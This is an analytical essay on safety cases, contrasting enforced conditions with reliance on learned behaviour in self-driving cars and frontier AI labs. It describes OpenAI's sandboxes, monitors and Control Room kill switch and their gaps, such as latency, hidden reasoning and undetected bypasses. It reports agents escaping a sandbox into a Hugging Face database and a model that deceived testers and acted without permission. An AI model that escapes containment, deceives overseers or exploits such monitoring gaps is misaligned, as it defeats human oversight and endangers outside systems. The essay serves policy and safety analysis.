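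The calculation is rough. The $10,000 figure holds only if the company also limits how much can go out before a person looks, and the present conditions set no such limit. A 1 in 100 chance that the gate has a hole reduces its benefit by only about 1%. But an average understates a loss that would bankrupt the company, which is another reason to keep the gate.

### The case for the more capable system

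The calculation values a refusal at $5 of somebody's time. That is fair for invoices, but people who favour systems that are more capable and harder to check point out that a refusal can cost far more elsewhere. They also argue that such systems can handle situations the rule-writers did not foresee, and that a good measured record should count for more than a readable rule. Much of their best evidence comes from self-driving cars.

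Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, said in 2025 that the company used to prefer separate modules because they were easier to debug, but found it very hard to write human values as code (quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). Tesla replaced the modules with a neural network trained end to end, meaning one training process adjusts everything from the sensor inputs to the driving commands. One of Elluswamy's examples, according to the news site Teslarati, is a puddle next to an empty oncoming lane. A car with a rule against entering that lane drives through the water, while a network trained on human driving can learn when people go around.

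Alex Kendall, who runs the British company Wayve, also rejects hand-engineered components, and Wayve argues that a single network adapts more easily to new cities. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) notes that driving situations are effectively unlimited, so nobody can write a rule for each. It reports that networks trained on millions of hours of driving respond appropriately to construction zones and emergency vehicles without being programmed to. Even Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving.

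This is a strong argument against driving by rules, but a weaker one against using rules to limit a learned driver. A rule about stopping distance still applies to an obstacle nobody foresaw. In Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' simulation, the network mistook a painted wall for open road and accelerated towards it. The guard stopped the vehicle because the guard's radar check detects solid objects without having to recognise them.

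### What the driving records show

If a learned system crashes less often than the alternatives, keeping it off the road until engineers can verify it leads to avoidable deaths. The most favourable figure, reported in Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), is Waymo's own comparison of its cars with human drivers. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the company checks every path its driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law, but it describes this checking layer as AI-based too. By Bloomfield and Rushby's standard, a safety case for these cars therefore has to rely on learned components. A regulator who had insisted on a guard without AI might have kept Waymo's cars off the road.

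The 95% figure comes from the company and covers serious crashes, which are common enough to count. Fatal crashes are much rarer. Even 200 million miles without one would show, at 95% confidence, only that they happen less than once in about 67 million miles. American drivers have roughly one in 100 million, so a perfect record over that distance couldn't establish that the cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers.

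Tesla's record is much weaker. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs) counts nine crashes in about 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, all with a safety monitor in the car. With so few crashes, the true rate could be from about one in 30,000 miles to one in 120,000. Jacobs estimates that human drivers crash about once every 200,000 miles, after adjusting for unreported crashes, although Tesla's nine included minor ones.

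Tesla claims that its supervised software has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Motorhead (2026) replies in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critic's newsletter, that crashes have increased faster than miles driven. Neither figure measures the software alone, because a person is supervising it.

These records don't settle which design is better. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo adds lidar, radar and detailed maps. Waymo also has far more driverless experience, and *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that its cars still drive seven times as many miles each week as Tesla's robotaxis.

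### When refusing does harm

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic signals across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person at the company to confirm before they proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others.

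A robotaxi waiting for confirmation is doing what a cautious gate would require. This fallback worked for one car at a time but failed when many cars needed it at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen cars could block the streets after an earthquake or during a fire. Waymo responded by having its cars pull over and park, and later by giving them more information about regional power cuts, as Smart Cities Dive reported. Better information reduces needless refusals here, as it does in Wan and colleagues' theorem.

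Patiño Idarraga and colleagues want driving tests to treat a cautious stop and a collision as completely different outcomes. That seems right for a single car on a quiet street, but it is less convincing when the car stops in front of a fire engine. The invoice company's clerk has the same weakness on a smaller scale. The gate normally sends people 80 invoices a day, but if a fault empties the payee list, it sends them all 400 at once.

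### The case for limits on learned driving

Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, argues that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car can't reload and try again as a chatbot user can. He said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems did not meet Waymo's safety standard at the scale it operates. Axios points out that the industry-wide standards Waymo wants would also protect its head start.

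In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, two of the Mobileye researchers who devised RSS, give a mathematical reason for caution. They start from the facts that dangerous situations are rare in driving data and that, in ordinary situations, the data show only one of several correct actions. The network learns something useful from each rare example, but the far more numerous ordinary examples change it at random.

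In their simplified network, the data needed to learn a situation grows as 1/p², where p is how often the situation occurs, so a situation ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much data. They also use a scaling exponent from research on language models, under which error falls as the amount of data raised to the power −0.1. At that rate, reducing the error a hundredfold takes 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as much data.

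The second result depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.25, which they derive for data with fewer rare cases, the same improvement takes 100 million times as much data. The proof is for a network with one hidden layer, and they only conjecture that deeper networks do worse. They also concede that end-to-end learning can work. In *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), they recommend a tool that searches for a system's failures, so that developers don't have to wait to find them by driving more miles.

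The two sides are closer in practice than these statements suggest. Understanding AI points out that Waymo also trains its driving model end to end and that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". According to Schwiger's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mobileye is adding a slower layer that interprets the social context of a scene, above the layer that makes immediate decisions. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that most published work on end-to-end driving offers better test scores instead of formal guarantees, but notes that developers can add runtime checks without giving up end-to-end learning. Developers therefore seem to disagree mainly about how much of the checking can be learned.

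### Do readable models lose accuracy?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that readable models are often as accurate as black-box models. Her claim was mainly about data in tables with meaningful columns, such as a person's age or number of past offences. In one of her examples, three short rules predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts used. Semenova, Rudin and Parr later suggested that this is partly because, when many different models fit the data almost equally well, a simple one is likely to be among them.

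That is still a good reason to try a readable model first on a table of loan applications. It applies less well to driving. Early systems described each vehicle with attributes that a programmer chose, such as its type and speed. Waymo's system now learns how to represent each object during training, because a hand-made list can omit something important.

*Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) tried feeding checkable reasoning into two learned parts of a driving planner. This changed the planner's choices and made the reasoning's influence checkable for a safety argument, but it did not improve the planner's driving.

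A safety case built on a gate doesn't depend on Rudin's claim, because only the conditions have to be readable. Where her claim holds, a company may be able to use a readable model and give up less capability.

### Which tasks favour which design

The case for a gate gets stronger as the potential harm gets more severe, because the break-even failure rate soon falls below anything that testing can show. But refusals can also cause harm. A ventilator gate that stops the air when its checks are inconclusive would be worse than no gate. A task with no safe fallback therefore favours the more capable system, or at least a gate that rarely intervenes.

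A safety case can rely more on the model when the possible harms are reversible. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that for new technologies it can be reasonable to tolerate some failures, recover from them and learn. They don't extend this to irreversible harms or to systems too important to fail. If the invoice agent pays a supplier twice, the company can ask for the money back, but it can't expect a thief to return money the agent sent him.

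A gate also works only if the harm can be defined in terms of the actions the gate checks. Bloomfield and Rushby note that fault tolerance depends on well-defined safety requirements, since otherwise nothing can recognise an error. Such requirements are hard to write for medical advice, so the developer of a medical chatbot has to rely mostly on the model's training and tests, and perhaps on a doctor's review.

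Finally, the gate is more worthwhile when models change often, because the evidence for it can carry over to each new model, while a model's track record has to be rebuilt. If the invoice company replaces its model every six months, each model handles about 50,000 payments. If there are no failures, the company can be 95% confident that the model's failure rate is below about 1 in 17,000. If the gate costs $1 per invoice, that justifies dropping it only if a failure would cost less than about $17,000 more without it. A company that kept one model for ten years without a failure could justify dropping the gate for extra losses of up to about $330,000 per failure.

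## Do the safety cases of frontier AI developers rest on such conditions?

Frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, replace their models every few months and worry about harms too rare and severe to test for. A safety case built on enforced conditions should therefore suit them. OpenAI now relies partly on such conditions while it trains a model. After training, OpenAI's safety argument depends more on how the model behaves.

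OpenAI changed its practices after agents it was testing escaped from their isolated environment in July 2026 and broke into a database at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published its first guidelines on the subject, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader, often another AI model, scores the results. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such run with a frontier model. It calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and admits that making one as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is hard, because models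 become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

The table sorts the main recommendations as described in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express), *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (the Chinese news site IT之家) and *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz). A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep a program away from other systems.

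| Recommendation | Type | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Store agents' transcripts where nobody can edit them | Condition | The storage system |
| Hide the model's reasoning from automated graders | Condition | Which data the graders receive |
| Keep the model inside a sandbox | Condition | The sandbox, the network and every service the model can reach |
| Let each of several senior managers veto a run | Condition | A record of approvals, and the managers' judgement |
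| Pause a run if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time | Mixed | A timer, and a monitor that has to raise the alert |
| Set a limit on how often the model may recognise that it is in a test | Mixed | A measurement of the model's behaviour |
| Remove tasks that reward cheating, and penalise cheating | Claim about behaviour | What the model learns from the change |
| Test the model's alignment, including under worst-case stress | Claim about behaviour | Whether the tests resemble real use |
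| Monitor the run for misaligned actions | Claim about behaviour | How well the monitor recognises them |

The first two conditions are the clearest, but neither restricts what the model can do to the outside world. Write-once storage prevents changes to saved records, so investigators can trust the transcripts even if an agent tried to hide what it did. Graders should not see the model's reasoning because they might reward reasoning that looks harmless. The model could then learn to leave its real plans out of its reasoning, and monitors that read the reasoning would miss them. Both conditions protect evidence about the model's behaviour, so they mainly support a safety case that relies on the model behaving well.

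The sandbox does restrict the model. OpenAI recommends repeatedly having checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) try to escape the sandbox, and closing any gaps they find. This is a good way to find gaps, but a failed attempt shows only that one checkpoint couldn't escape. A later checkpoint may be better at escaping, so the developer has to keep repeating the tests.

Other recommendations are about people, since no gate can make a manager read a safety case carefully. The managers in charge of a run should be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and the company should consider both in their performance reviews. Staff should also be able to trace where the output of a misaligned model went, for example into the training data of another model.

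Mowshowitz thinks that following the full list would be a great improvement on current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants developers to count prevented attempts at misconduct as incidents. A gate would make that easy, since each refusal records a prevented attempt. Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that OpenAI assumes training must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. He would let a company train only if it can guarantee that it will not interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses.

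### A gate for research jobs

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a system that enforces part of this, called Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment, and the job gets an ID from Control Room. If the job uses a model as an agent, it must have an approved safety case.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends its ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
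3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitor or a researcher has stopped the job, the engine refuses to produce more output.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the job's other code may keep running but gets nothing more from the model.

This is close to Anderson's reference monitor. OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because researchers constantly change the code of individual jobs, while every request takes one of a few central paths through the engine. If Control Room fails, the engine refuses all requests. The Russian news site The Insider reported in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* that this rule already applied to frontier research and would cover the remaining jobs within days. OpenAI also keeps checking for models that run outside the system,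 which can detect a bypass but not prevent one.

Control Room enforces the condition that a job can run only while it has approval and nobody has stopped it. Anyone can understand this condition, but it doesn't limit what the model does while the job is running. A person or another model has to notice the danger first. Control Room then takes up to 35 seconds to act, because the engine stores recent answers to cope with the volume of requests, and the agent can keep acting during that time.

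Noticing the danger can take much longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that under targets OpenAI set in August, the monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both steps took the full time and no monitor stopped the job automatically, the job would run for an hour before the 35 seconds began. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

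### From containment to alignment

*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) describes how OpenAI's safeguards change from stage to stage. During training, OpenAI doesn't yet know how well aligned a model is, so it relies heavily on containment. Its frontier models train in sandboxes with few privileges, inside virtual machines that separate the work from the underlying computer, on a cluster cut off from the internet.

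"No live internet access" is the same kind of condition as the invoice company's rule that the agent can't reach the bank directly. An engineer can test it by trying to connect to an outside address.

OpenAI can't keep this condition once people want to use the model for practical work. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI's employees can give a model wider access to the internet, Slack, and the company's code and infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, protections in the surrounding system and live monitoring. After release, customers may run the model on their own computers through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

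The safety case therefore relies more on the model itself just as the model gains the means to do more harm. This is reasonable if OpenAI has learned enough about the model by then, and the company does require a safety review before each new stage. But the evidence can be misleading. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that behaved badly in limited internal use, in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not tested for. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new evaluations, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. Because the new evaluations are based on the failures that employees happened to see, they may miss others.

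Some protections in the surrounding system could also be conditions, but OpenAI can't write most of them because it doesn't know which suppliers the invoice company pays or how much money the company can afford to lose. A customer that wants a safety case based on such conditions has to build the gate that enforces them, and the developer can't show in its own safety case that the customer has done so.

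OpenAI cites the July incident as its reason for not relying on sandboxing alone. It wants several layers, so that if one fails, another can prevent the harm, limit it or alert staff. The layers have to fail for different reasons, as the A340's fuel system showed. A second incident supports using several layers. On 20 September, a configuration error gave a research model in training limited internet access. According to The Insider, OpenAI says that its monitor, another AI model, detected this.

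The two incidents also show that OpenAI's containment was far more complex than a gate of a few hundred lines of code. By Littlewood and Rushby's standard, they rule out any claim that it was probably perfect. OpenAI has largely rebuilt its research systems and now tests them by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. A cautious assessor would give the new systems only modest credit until they have their own record.

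### What the safeguards cost

Help Net Security reports that OpenAI estimates monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the model activity it covers. With a fixed number of chips, the model can therefore do about one sixth less work when monitored. The extra computing runs classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and automated investigators that follow up on suspicious cases. Both rely on learned judgements, so the 20% is for checking the model's behaviour, not for enforcing conditions.

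Containment measures have delayed OpenAI's work. In the summer, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and extended monitoring. It wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had temporarily slowed scaling. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, and many other workloads waited until engineers moved them to safer environments. After the September incident, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. The Insider reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models offline.

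Containment would probably slow a company less in the long term than these delays did, because OpenAI was rebuilding its systems after failures. A company that had designed the isolation first would have done that work only once. Training without the internet may also limit what a model can learn for as long as the condition is in force.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both provide for safety cases in their safety frameworks, as Feakins and colleagues note. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for an "affirmative case" that it had identified the main risks from models with misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025). That wording allowed the case to rest on enforced conditions but didn't require it to.

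In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz describes its main elements in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with its threat models, evidence, safeguards and analysis. The report is supposed to give a complete account of a model's risks, including those that competitors' models already pose. Anthropic also maintains a plan for future safety work, and its chief executive, board and certain others can block major advances in capability.

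A Risk Report can include enforced conditions. For example, Anthropic's security measures must now protect against insiders as well as outsiders, and some of them presumably work whatever the model does. But the policy as a whole depends on Anthropic's judgement. Mowshowitz calls it a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. He concludes that it depends mainly on trust in the company. In terms of the invoice example, the policy is closer to an instruction to stay under $10,000 than to a gate that blocks larger payments.

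Google DeepMind's framework also relies on people's decisions. It defines its thresholds by what a model can do, such as significantly helping a non-expert develop a known biological threat. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, when a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan. Reaching the threshold restricts the model only if that plan includes a restriction.

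Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI examined how such arrangements might fail, using public information from all three companies. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports their findings. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI both monitored their internal coding agents after sessions ended. OpenAI's monitor covered about 99.9% of this traffic, with a delay of roughly half an hour. At Anthropic, people read about thirty summaries a week. A warning could therefore arrive after someone had added the agent's code to the company's software. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring and added Control Room, so the finding is partly out of date for that company.

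Human review had a different weakness, which is that reviewers tend to accept the explanation the agent submits with its code of what it meant to do. A gate has much the same flaw if it relies on a "manager has approved" field that the agent fills in. The researchers also found that a named role could approve temporary use of a model before an audit was complete, but that the public record did not list anyone responsible for withdrawing it.

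### The criticism from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that safety cases for frontier AI start too late. As they read the literature, most of these cases justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that testers didn't find dangerous behaviour. Aircraft makers also test their products, such as for bird strikes, but they base their safety cases mainly on the engineering decisions they made throughout development. For an AI model, such decisions might include changing the training methods to limit its biological weapons capabilities. Managers might also decide in advance whether to build a more capable design whose reasoning people can't follow.

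*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), one of the papers Feakins and colleagues criticise, does ask developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counts design, training and fine-tuning as development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the paper discusses the whole life of a system, but only briefly. OpenAI's September guidelines are stronger evidence against their criticism, because they apply before a training run may continue. But the guidelines cover one stage, and Feakins and colleagues also object to separate cases for separate stages, since a decision at one stage affects the risks at the next.

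A developer could answer that AI developers, unlike engine makers, often don't know what a design decision will do. Feakins and colleagues think established methods still apply to a new technology. A gate partly avoids this dispute because engineers decide to build it before the model goes into use, as the York researchers would want, and don't have to predict what training will do to the model.

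*Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that safety cases can help show decision-makers that frontier AI is safe. Feakins and colleagues also disagree with this paper, which they take to imply that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. They think that culture matters more as systems become more capable. Mowshowitz reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in 2026, also wants people to look beyond specific rules and laws to culture. This concern applies to a case based on conditions too, because people approve the conditions, edit the lists and decide whether to make exceptions.

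Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose a broader structure in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. A safety case should be balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG), meaning that it should weigh safety against other values such as privacy and fairness, connect the technical argument to the social one, and follow established safety practice. They divide the case into four linked arguments, about ethics, the whole system, any model trained for a specific purpose, and any general-purpose model in the system. Gates, backups and human oversight belong in the argument about the whole system.

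Their main complaint about frontier AI cases is that developers ask whether a model has dangerous capabilities without considering where people will use it. The developer of a general-purpose model can't know all its uses. The structure allows for this to some extent, because the invoice company could write the argument about its own payments and connect it to the developer's evidence about the model. But the broader the case, the less of it can rest on a few conditions, because a program that can check an account number can't decide whether fewer thefts justify a loss of privacy.

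Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics have pointed to a lack of robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that industries adopt them largely because they seem sensible. Safety cases can also turn into paperwork, a danger that a review highlighted after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006.

### Greenblatt's doubts

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that writing safety cases could make researchers worse at judging risk, because someone whose task is to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons to believe it. He would prefer developers to collect and publish evidence about risks, including evidence that a model is dangerous, especially since people disagree so much about how large the risks are.

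Feakins and colleagues reply that this describes a badly made safety case. Safety engineers have long warned against "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms a decision that someone has already made. A proper case collects evidence about hazards throughout development. Joshua Clymer, who helped introduce safety cases to the field, says that working on them improved his thinking by making him consider failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. But he agrees with Greenblatt that risk reports, which Anthropic has adopted, are the better format for now.

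Conditions reduce the problem that Greenblatt describes but don't remove it. An engineer may want the gate to work, but a forbidden payment that gets through in a test shows that it doesn't. Wishful thinking can more easily affect the claim that the company can accept whatever harm the conditions don't cover. OpenAI's guidelines include written dissents, which could help if the dissenter's career doesn't depend on the manager who wants the run to continue.

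Greenblatt also has doubts about companies' incentives. He thinks that if powerful AI arrives within a few years, companies probably won't be able to make safety cases that justify high confidence, because their security will be too weak and they won't be able to rule out models that deliberately deceive them. He also thinks a company is unlikely to slow down on its own for lack of such a case. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 and its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra are some evidence against this last prediction. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. But the pauses were short and followed incidents. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also described the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra as normal business, since the model would not have been good for users. Neither the pauses nor the decision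 shows that OpenAI would stop for long because a safety case was too weak.

### Who outside the company can check the conditions?

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. Depending on the task, the assessors can see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible.

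- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers, whether they do so in tests, whether they have tried to in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A broader assessment of the monitors still depends on agreement about its scope.
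- Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Nearly all of this is about the models' behaviour and how OpenAI measures it. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. As he describes the programme, no assessor is assigned to confirm that graders can't see the model's reasoning, that nobody can alter the transcripts, or that the training cluster is offline. Yet an outsider could check these conditions more easily than almost anything else in the safety case. An auditor can try to edit a stored transcript or open a connection from the cluster without needing a theory of how models learn to deceive.

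The assessors also work under restrictions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In September, Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired say that the November agreements fall short of that promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that during his last week at the company, auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access.

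OpenAI says the programme fulfils its commitments under the White House accord, which six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to reports by the Associated Press and Forbes. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. That body could specify which conditions a developer should enforce, so that auditors would have definite requirements to check.

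The US government also asks developers to submit their most powerful models for a cybersecurity assessment 30 days before release. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the government doesn't plan to publish the details, so outsiders can't tell what a model had to pass.

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to assess and report catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal models in some cases where a model might circumvent oversight. It therefore mostly doesn't cover training runs, where OpenAI relies most on enforced conditions.

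In Illinois, SB 315 provides for audits of frontier developers from 2028. Auditors will learn more about the conditions if they may test the systems than if they may only read the developer's account of them. Auditors would also need to return without notice, because an engineer can change a network rule the day after an inspection.
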